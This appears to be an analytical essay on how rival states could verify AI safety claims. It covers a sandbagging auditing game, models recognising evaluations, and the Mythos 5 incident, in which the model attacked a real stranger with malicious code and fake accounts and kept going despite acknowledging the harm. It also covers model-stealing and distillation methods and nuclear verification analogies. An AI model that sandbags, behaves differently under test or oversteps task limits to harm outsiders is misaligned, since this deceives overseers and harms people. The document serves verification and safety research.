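The final game had two phases. In the first, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on the models' activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations per task. Nobody told it between the phases how it had done. These were its estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging:

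| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

After phase one, the blue team was right only about Oak, and it wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. With training access, it was right about Cedar and Maple but wrong about Oak, so it got two of the five models right. Coin tosses would get two and a half right on average. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its estimates because the rules rewarded confident answers.

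### Why honest models looked guilty

The blue team relied mostly on transcripts and prompts in phase one, and both produced false alarms. An automated reviewer flagged Baobab's score of 49.9 per cent on the science questions as a possible attempt to look neither weak nor strong. The team distrusted Yew partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Small models do this naturally, but the team had expected a more capable one.

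If an honest developer padded its model with inactive weights to hide the architecture, the rival would see a large model with the ability of a smaller one and might reasonably suspect sandbagging.

The blue team also tried many system prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that a sandbagging model would improve more than an honest one, but some honest models improved more than Cedar. Probes gave a better signal, with clearly raised deception scores on Cedar. However, Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

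### What one correct example revealed

The most successful method was to train a model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a test problem, then test it on the remaining problems. This restored all of Cedar's hidden ability. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

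The password had raised that score by only 13 points, so the size of the improvement was a poor guide to how much Oak had been hiding. Honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. In tic-tac-toe, most models scored almost perfectly because the opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves.

Brief training was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Removing it may be enough to check a "cannot" claim, because if the model still scores below the agreed limit after training, the rival has less need to know whether it was sandbagging before. If the model scores above the limit, the two sides may argue about whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. That matters less to a rival worried about theft, because a thief with the weights could do the same training.

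The example has to come from the right task. Training Cedar on one task usually brought out its ability on others, but this didn't work on Oak, whose sandbagging was narrower. Training the models not to refuse did not bring out hidden ability in either. A rival worried about weapons would therefore need a correct solution to a weapons problem, which is dangerous to write down. For a task that no person or trusted model can do, the rival would have no correct solution to train on.

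### What the artificial models show about real ones

The game is most informative about the danger of a dishonest developer, because the red team trained its models to underperform, as such a developer would. It shows that a few people can build a model that outsiders fail to catch in 160 person-hours, even when the outsiders hold the weights and can see every prompt. A rival outside the enclave would have less access. The rules also stopped the red team from training its models against probes, which a dishonest developer could do.

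The game is weaker evidence about a model that starts sandbagging without anyone training it to. Such a model might be easier to catch if it wrote out its plan in its reasoning. But it might be harder to catch if it resisted attempts to bring out its ability, whereas a password-locked model may be unusually easy to unlock. The game also didn't measure how often ordinary training produces models that sandbag.

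It also can't provide a reliable detection rate, because it had one blue team and ten models across the practice and final games, and both sandbagging models in the final game came from Llama-3.3-70B. All the tasks had clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to notice in open-ended work.

### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. The models' AUROC, a measure of how well they told the two kinds apart, ranged from 76 to 89 per cent, where guessing would give 50. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. Google's score rose from 76 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 87 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

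Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, because a model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly. A model could hide its awareness by deliberately doing badly on this test too, and nobody has yet solved that problem.

Anthropic instead looks for awareness of testing in its models' internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's finding that, in 43 per cent of transcripts from its automated behaviour tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals linked awareness of the test to a particular choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect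 on behaviour. A rival would need that estimate to decide how far to discount a good result.

### The Mythos 5 incident

An accident in July 2026 allowed researchers to compare how a model treated a real person with how it behaved in simulations. UK AISI had set Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyber misuse. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the challenge that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it.

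UK AISI then built 100 simulated challenges to see how often models would attack outsiders in this way. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report the results for eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
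| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, though when asked afterwards, it identified the test's purpose 45 per cent of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

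A certificate would hide this uncertainty about how the models would behave in other situations. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 would both receive a valid proof of a perfect score. But GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack if an attack looked easier. Opus 5.5 might behave differently when it didn't suspect a test. A rival would need the models' written reasoning to see this difference.

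The incident also shows the weakness of tests that only ask a model what it would do. The researchers replayed the original challenge and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, unrelated person. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. When its notes also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs. Most of the other models also showed some gap between their answers and their actions, though the size of the gap depended on how the question was worded. Järviniemi's team suspects that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reasoning toward whatever conclusion let it finish the task. If so, its answers would be unreliable even if it had no plan to deceive anyone.

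Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, and a model that thinks its situation isn't real may take less care. A developer whose model failed an agreed test could therefore argue that the failure didn't count. But in the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Two rivals could adopt that rule before they see any results.

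### Secret questions chosen after the commitment

The simplest countermeasure is to send secret questions to an enclave after the developer has committed to the model's weights, so that the developer can't train the model on them. The developer can still train the model beforehand to recognise the general style of a test. A model that has learned to recognise tests without its developer's knowledge will also recognise new questions as easily as old ones.

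This reveals little about the weights, but the developer gives up control over what the rival measures. A set of questions supposedly about weapons could include some that reveal how good the model is at ordinary chemistry. Reporting only whether the model passed would limit how much the rival learns.

### Tests that resemble real use

More realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. UK AISI built a system that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and models considered that they might be in a test much less often than they did in the standard version of the same software. Small details can still reveal the test. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, the agent OpenClaw worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators from inside a closed test environment, despite precautions.

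An enclave makes it harder to keep the model from recognizing a test, because the developer has inspected the test program and knows what the test environment will look like. The rival could supply the web pages, files and user messages separately, after the commitment. Leaving internet access on would make the test more realistic still, but Mythos 5 reached a real person that way, and UK AISI no longer leaves it on by default.

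Testers can avoid inventing a scene by replaying real conversations with a new model's replies, but this doesn't remove every clue that it's a test. Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages of such conversations and found that the model that wrote the original still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test to other models. They recommend using conversations from the same family as the model being tested, and those conversations usually belong to the developer.

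Realistic tests therefore reveal information about the developer's business, such as its system prompts, its tools, its users' conversations and the work it gives its own agents. The conversations may also contain customers' secrets. To avoid this, the developer could load the material into the enclave without showing it to the rival, but the rival would then need evidence that the material was genuine. If network taps had recorded hashes of the developer's traffic, the rival could pick some of those hashes at random and have the enclave replay the matching conversations.

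Even tests that perfectly imitated ordinary use wouldn't expose a model that misbehaves only when it receives a secret signed trigger, because ordinary users never send one. Realistic tests therefore work better against a model that recognises tests than against a developer that has built in such a trigger.

### Training a copy inside an enclave

For a "cannot" claim, the auditing game suggests that the rival should ask to train the model. The two sides could do it like this:

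1. The developer commits to the weights, and the enclave makes a temporary copy of the model.
2. The rival sends in a few correct solutions and a separate set of test questions.
3. The enclave trains the copy on the solutions and gives it the test.
4. It does the same with a public model of similar ability, to show how much the solutions teach a model that isn't hiding anything.
5. It reports whether the developer's model stayed below the agreed limit, and deletes both copies.

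Suppose the limit is 30 per cent, and training raises the developer's model from 10 to 45 per cent but the public model only from 10 to 15. The rival would have good reason to suspect a hidden ability. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because honest models in the auditing game improved by different amounts.

Taylor's blue team had the weights on its own machines, so the game didn't test whether this would work in an enclave. Training needs more memory than running a model, and the largest models already strain today's enclaves. The developer would also have to let the rival's data change a copy of its weights, and make sure that only the agreed result left the enclave.

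This countermeasure requires the developer to reveal more about its model's ability than the other two do, because it measures how capable someone could make the model rather than what the model does by default. A rival state might use that figure to plan its own research or estimate a military threat. The enclave would also briefly contain a version of the model trained to solve weapons problems, which would be worse to lose than the original.

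Training a copy of the model doesn't help to check a claim that the model refuses harmful requests. A short round of training can remove refusals even from an honestly trained model, so if the copy starts helping, the tester learns nothing about how the original behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

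## What a rival learns from the verification itself

Training a copy of the model reveals more about its ability than most other checks, but every check reveals something beyond its verdict, even if the weights never leave the developer's control. Five kinds of information can leak:

| What leaks | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|
| The score | Judge how capable the model is |
| The model's answers | Train another model to imitate it |
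| Output probabilities and activations | Work out the model's structure, and perhaps some of its weights |
| Elicitation methods | Get more out of other models |
| Dangerous test questions | Learn from the questions themselves |

How much a score reveals depends on the claim. If the developer claims that its model refuses weapons requests, three failures in 3,000 reveal little about ability, because strong and weak models can both refuse. If it claims that the model can't answer weapons questions, the score measures the ability the developer wants to keep secret. The test itself can also help a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that a good measure of a dangerous ability can guide anyone trying to build a model with that ability.

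### How much each result can contain

If the model answers each of the 3,000 requests in 500 tokens, it produces 1.5 million tokens. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits, or roughly two bytes, so the answers fill about 3 megabytes.

Activations take up far more space. Meta's LLaMA 65B, an older open model, has 65 billion weights, and each of its 80 layers passes on 8,192 activations per token. At two bytes a number, the weights fill 130 gigabytes, and the activations for a single token fill 1.3 megabytes. The sizes for a model of that shape would be roughly:

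| What leaves the test | Size |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| The number of failures | 12 bits |
| A verdict on each request | 375 bytes |
| All the answers | 3 megabytes |
| The 20 likeliest tokens at each position, with probabilities | 120 megabytes |
| Activations from one layer | 25 gigabytes |
| Activations from all 80 layers | 2 terabytes |

The last recording would be 15 times as large as the weights, and it would exceed their size after about 200 answers. Much of it would be repetitive, so it wouldn't necessarily contain all the weights, but some would be easy to work out. If a recording includes the numbers that go into a table of weights and the numbers that come out, each token gives the rival a set of equations. For a table with 8,192 inputs, about 8,192 sufficiently varied tokens are enough to solve for every weight in it, and 17 answers contain that many.

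A result too small to leak the weights can still reveal something valuable, since one "fail" on an ability test could show a hostile state that a model can help with a weapon and is worth stealing. A rival can also learn more by combining small results. If it may ask whether the same score clears one pass mark after another, it can find the exact number of failures from 12 replies, because each reply halves the range. The two sides therefore need to fix the pass mark and the number of tests in advance.

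### Training a copycat on the answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and competitors can do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

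In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accused six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. For example, it says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic and the agencies both have an interest in the dispute, but their figures give a sense of the scale.

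The 3,000 test answers would add about one exchange for every 5,300 in a campaign of 16 million. Most would be refusals, which could teach a copycat little except to refuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Even a 99 per cent cut would leave 160,000 of the 16 million exchanges.

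Some tests would reveal much more. If 3,000 agent runs took 200,000 tokens each, the transcripts would contain 600 million tokens of the model planning, using tools and correcting its mistakes. The model might also be unreleased or running without its usual filters, in which case the rival couldn't get the same answers from an ordinary account. Written reasoning is especially valuable to anyone copying a model, and Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. But a rival needs to read the tested model's reasoning to see why it held back from an attack.

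Defences against distillation can also interfere with verification. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each request in such an attack may look harmless, so a provider has to look for patterns across many requests. A rival that sends thousands of test questions through ordinary accounts would produce a similar pattern. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If the developer did this to the rival, the rival would no longer be testing the product that other customers use. To prevent this, the developer would have to exempt the rival's accounts, but it would then know which accounts they were and could serve them a better-behaved model.

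### Recovering part of a model from its probabilities

Researchers distinguish copying what a model does from recovering its parts. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered parts of commercial models through the interface available to any paying customer.

The last layer of a language model turns a few thousand activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose it received only two activations, *a* and *b*, and gave four tokens the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. For any prompt, the first two scores would determine the other two. Someone who collected enough lists of scores could see that two numbers determine each list, and infer that the layer has two inputs. Carlini and colleagues used the same method on layers with thousands of inputs. On an open model with 2,048, they found that after about the first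 2,048 lists, each further list was a weighted sum of earlier ones.

OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to the scores of chosen tokens. The team added a large bonus to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a fixed reference token. It then measured the difference between each token's score and the reference token's, and subtracted the bonus. Repeating this for the remaining tokens gave a complete list of scores for each prompt.

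The attack recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The one thing it couldn't recover was an unknown mixing of the layer's inputs, which can't be worked out from outputs alone. It also found the number of inputs to the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked the team not to publish. The last layer is a small part of a large model, with about 262 million weights in LLaMA 65B, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layers underneath, because those aren't simple multiplications.

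OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the team warned them. The paper's suggested defences include removing the bonus, adding noise to the scores, and refusing requests that use both the bonus and the probabilities, since the attack is ten times cheaper with both. A provider can also add fake inputs to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is. Interfaces still commonly return up to 20 probabilities per position, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), but every version of the 2024 attack also needed the bonus.

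Later work puts more emphasis on copying a model's behaviour. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that attackers need fewer and fewer requests, which gives providers less time to notice them. *JudgeStealer* (2026) studies how to copy a model's ability to judge other models' answers. A developer or rival that supplies a secret judge for a safety test therefore has reason to worry about how many of the judge's verdicts the other side sees.

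A safety test can avoid leaking probabilities and activations by using them only inside the enclave, as with a lie detector that reports only its alarms. But the hardware running the model can still leak some of the model's structure. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker on the same server recovered the sizes of all of a model's hidden layers, so a rival that hosts the enclave might learn the architecture without reading any output.

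### Methods and questions as secrets

Good elicitation draws out more of what a model can do, which makes safety tests stronger and products better. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks and is now in some reasoning models' system prompts. A developer that used its best elicitation methods to prove to a rival that its model can't build a weapon would also show the rival how to improve its own models. If the rival brought better methods to the test, the developer would learn them.

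An enclave could keep the method secret, but then the other side couldn't tell whether the tester had made a serious effort. Running the same hidden method on a public model would give both sides some evidence that it works, if it raised that model's score as much as the best published methods do.

When test questions are dangerous, the rival has the secret to protect. The questions can teach weapons knowledge and reveal what the rival knows and fears. Bucknall and colleagues note that estimating the threat AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A hacking test based on a state's real power grid would show the developer's government where that state thinks it is vulnerable. FlashProve and zkLLMPoT require the developer to read the questions, so they are a poor choice for such a test.

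### Information barriers

Arms control inspectors faced a similar problem with plutonium from dismantled weapons. Measuring the radiation from a weapon part can confirm that it contains plutonium, but also reveals classified details of the weapon's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design of the verification system.

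The inspector would learn whether an item had three agreed properties: it contains plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and the mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold. An information barrier surrounds the instruments and lets out only a yes or a no. It combines several precautions:

1. Shielded cabinets stop radio and other signals from getting in or out.
2. The computers have no hard drives. They keep measurements in memory that goes blank without power, and run programs from chips that nobody can rewrite.
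3. The operator has only a few simple switches, and the results leave through a one-way connection.
4. A separate security circuit cuts the power if anyone opens the system during a secret measurement.

The inspector also needs a reason to trust the lights, so the system has an open mode in which the inspector measures unclassified plutonium and sees all the data. The measuring equipment gets no signal about which mode is on, so it should work the same way when the data are secret. Even so, Langner and colleagues call gaining confidence in the system one of the greatest challenges. Two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, where engineers couldn't see the data that would have explained them.

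An enclave that runs a safety test and reports only "pass" or "fail" is an information barrier in software. Both sides can also reproduce the open mode by running the same program on a public model and inspecting everything. But a language model may notice differences between a rehearsal and the real test and change its behavior, whereas plutonium emits the same radiation in either mode.

### The zero-knowledge warhead test

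An information barrier has to hide a secret that its instruments have already recorded. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, describes a way to compare two warheads without recording the secret. An earlier version, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles.

Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If each bag held 30 marbles and each bucket held 712, Bob now counts 742 in both. He knows that the bags were equal, but since he never saw how many marbles the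 buckets held before, he learns almost nothing about how many were in each bag.

In a warhead inspection, neutrons take the place of the marbles. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the inspection in detail. The inspection uses detectors filled with a material in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles.

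1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead that the inspector believes is real, and on the number of bubbles, say 1,200, that the beam would leave in each detector with nothing in the way.
2. The host secretly preloads sets of detectors with the negative of the warhead's neutron image. Where the warhead lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles, the host puts in 700.
3. The inspector chooses the angle and energy of the beam, and decides at random which set of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under inspection.
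4. The beam passes through each item and adds its image to the negative.
5. If the item matches, every detector shows about 1,200 bubbles, with a random scatter of about 35 either way.

The inspector learns nothing about the warhead from this result, because they could have generated it themselves by drawing random numbers around 1,200. A zero-knowledge proof about a computation works the same way.

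A host with a fake warhead could prepare one negative for the real warhead and one for the fake. The inspector would then have a 50 per cent chance of pairing them wrongly, which would make both images uneven. If every mismatch shows up, the host's chance of going undetected through five rounds would be about 3 per cent.

Philippe and colleagues tested the method on cubes of steel and aluminium hidden under a hood. A matching arrangement gave a flat image. The detectors clearly revealed three altered arrangements. Replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one produced a weaker signal that would appear by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time. The experiment used one angle and one beam energy, and did not include plutonium.

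A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had already found two important weaknesses in the proposal, described in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015). The first is that the test shows only that the items are alike, so without a trusted reference they could all match an empty container. The second is that a failed test can reveal the secret. If the beam never came on, the inspector would see the preloaded negative, and even slight misalignments could add up to a picture over many inspections. Philippe and colleagues regard the risk of a leak as a possible deterrent to cheating, but a faulty beam would expose an honest host's secret too.

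### Where the comparison with a model breaks down

Two rivals can use the warhead test's method of random choice. After the developer has loaded the servers, the inspector can pick one at random and have a program compare the fingerprint of its weights with the commitment. This is easier than comparing warheads, because two copies of a file match exactly or not at all, and a mismatch doesn't reveal the weights.

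The difficulty is finding a trusted reference. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* proposes taking the reference warhead from a missile base during an unannounced visit, since a warhead on a working missile is presumably real. Similarly, a model taken from a busy server is presumably the one in use, but that isn't evidence that it's aligned. Matching every copy to it would show only that the copies are equally safe or unsafe.

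The rival therefore has to test for properties, as the Trilateral Initiative did. Glaser and colleagues warn that a host who knows the thresholds for such tests knows exactly which ways of cheating will go undetected. Similarly, a developer that knows a refusal test's pass mark can train its model until it just passes. Physicists agree on what plutonium measurements mean, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement on what passing a refusal test implies about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

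### A threshold, a score or the transcripts

A less detailed result leaks less about the model, but it is usually weaker evidence. Suppose a model passes if it gives no more than three harmful answers to the 3,000 weapons requests. If the enclave reports only "pass", the rival has to allow for three harmful answers, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 390, even if the model gave none. If the enclave reported the exact score, the bound for a model with no harmful answers would be one in a thousand.

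Allowing no failures would make "pass" as informative as the exact score, but honest developers could often fail the test. A model that fails once in 3,000 requests is three times as safe as the developer claims, yet it would fail this test 63 per cent of the time. With three failures allowed, it would pass 98 per cent of the time. The two sides could allow three failures and restore the bound of one in a thousand by using about 7,750 requests, so more testing can partly make up for a narrow output.

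Neither result shows how bad the harmful answers were. Three sentences from a school textbook would count the same as three complete sets of instructions. Full transcripts would show this, and let the rival check the judge's verdicts and look for signs that the model recognised the test. But they would also give the rival 3 megabytes of answers, possibly including weapons advice.

Releasing a random sample of 100 transcripts doesn't help much with rare failures. If the judge had wrongly cleared three harmful answers, the sample would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. Releasing just the answers that the judge flagged would take about 3 kilobytes and reveal how serious they were, but those are the answers the developer would most want to withhold.

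A better compromise is to agree on several counts before the test. The enclave could report how many answers were harmful, how many of those gave complete instructions, and how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test. Three such counts take at most 36 bits. The counts depend on an accurate judge and can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to count.

An AI inspector might overcome that last limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a model both sides trust could run the evaluation and confirm complex properties without revealing anything else. It could read every transcript inside the enclave, follow up anything odd, and release a verdict from an agreed list. The paper says this depends on favourable developments in AI. The rivals would also have to verify the inspector first, though they could build it from an open model and examine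 its weights freely.

A developer loses little by releasing the exact score and a few counts to support a claim about refusals. The exact score is sensitive when the claim is that the model can't do something, so it makes more sense to release only whether the model passed.

### What rivals can safely develop together

Rivals could reduce some of these leaks by designing the tests and equipment together, but joint research can leak secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of safety research by asking whether cooperation would advance AI generally, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or create openings for sabotage. They judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and shared protocols than on research infrastructure and evaluations.

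They think verification is safer than evaluation because it mostly confirms claims that someone has already made, whereas an evaluation may discover something new. For example, a method for proving how much computing a training run used probably won't help anyone build a better model. But they see a risk that one side could plant a backdoor in a jointly built verification tool and use it to fake compliance. To counter this, they propose developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

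Evaluations carry more risk, mainly because they involve elicitation methods and sensitive subjects such as hacking. Rivals could still collaborate on tests for bias or false statements, on the statistics of testing, and on general software for running tests. Bucknall and colleagues mention an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

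Some of this cooperation has begun among researchers. Shih and colleagues, who come from both the Chinese and the Western sides of the debate, discuss in their November paper how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. Such work could produce a public test program, an agreed enclosure and a standard way to report results, and each side could still keep its own questions, elicitation methods and model answers secret.

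## Independent evaluators between rivals

Even if two rivals wrote a test program together, someone would still have to judge whether each test was fair. A proof or an enclave can confirm a model's score, but not that the questions were too easy or that the developer hardly tried to bring out the model's ability. A person with enough access can notice such problems and ask about them.

### What a person can judge

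In early 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it couldn't yet do the whole job of even an entry-level researcher. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to Anthropic, none of them believed the model had reached the threshold. The non-profit METR asked how Anthropic had collected these answers, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems.

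The survey asked employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent, so it covered everything from impossible to almost even odds. Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, which could have led them to lower their estimates, though METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person with the rest.

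A zero-knowledge proof could have confirmed that Anthropic added up its survey data correctly, but it would not have revealed any of these problems. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a dangerous field of research during months of public use. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of which allows for the correction it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see what the evaluators changed.

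Assessing training practice calls for similar judgement. Suppose a developer says it never used a monitor's output as a reward, so training gave its model no incentive to hide its reasoning. The code and logs might support this, but an engineer might mention in an interview that the team discarded every version of the model that the monitor flagged, which could also favour models that hide their reasoning. After an incident, an evaluator can question the staff on duty separately, compare their accounts with the logs and find out whether anyone ignored a warning.

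Nobody else can rerun an interview, though, so its value to a rival depends on how far the rival trusts the interviewer.

### METR inside Anthropic

The fullest trial of this kind of access began in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the company gave six METR staff equipment and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they could use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team. According to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can't veto the conclusions they publish, but it can require them to remove sensitive information.

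On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which a rival would want to know before agreeing to a joint slowdown. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October, so it was well under way before the October announcement. METR interviewed about 15 employees. According to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic also provided figures on each stage of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

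*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

The assessment differs from METR's earlier reviews. One of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied on a single internal document, under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block publication.

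| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring review of the claim about automated research | Private supporting documents and answers to METR's questions | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| October review of the claim about misalignment | The internal risk report | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| November assessment of research speed | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact anything non-public | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

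The redactions increased with the evaluator's access. This may be hard to avoid, because an evaluator that sees more of a company's secrets will base more of its conclusions on them.

### What METR could still say

Under the agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

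Part of the evidence is public. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on an index of many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A reader with only the index couldn't tell whether Anthropic had barely sped up or nearly tripled its pace. METR thought a doubling was most likely, based partly on evidence it couldn't publish, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the research down.

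METR could also correct the company's public account. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

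In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A rival that had read only Anthropic's public report would have been more reassured.

### Why a rival has to take METR's word

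A rival can't check how METR weighed the hidden evidence. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa notes that METR's team wasn't unanimous about the main conclusion. The rival's own experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently. They would also notice that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR disclosed this but couldn't report how the computing power was divided.

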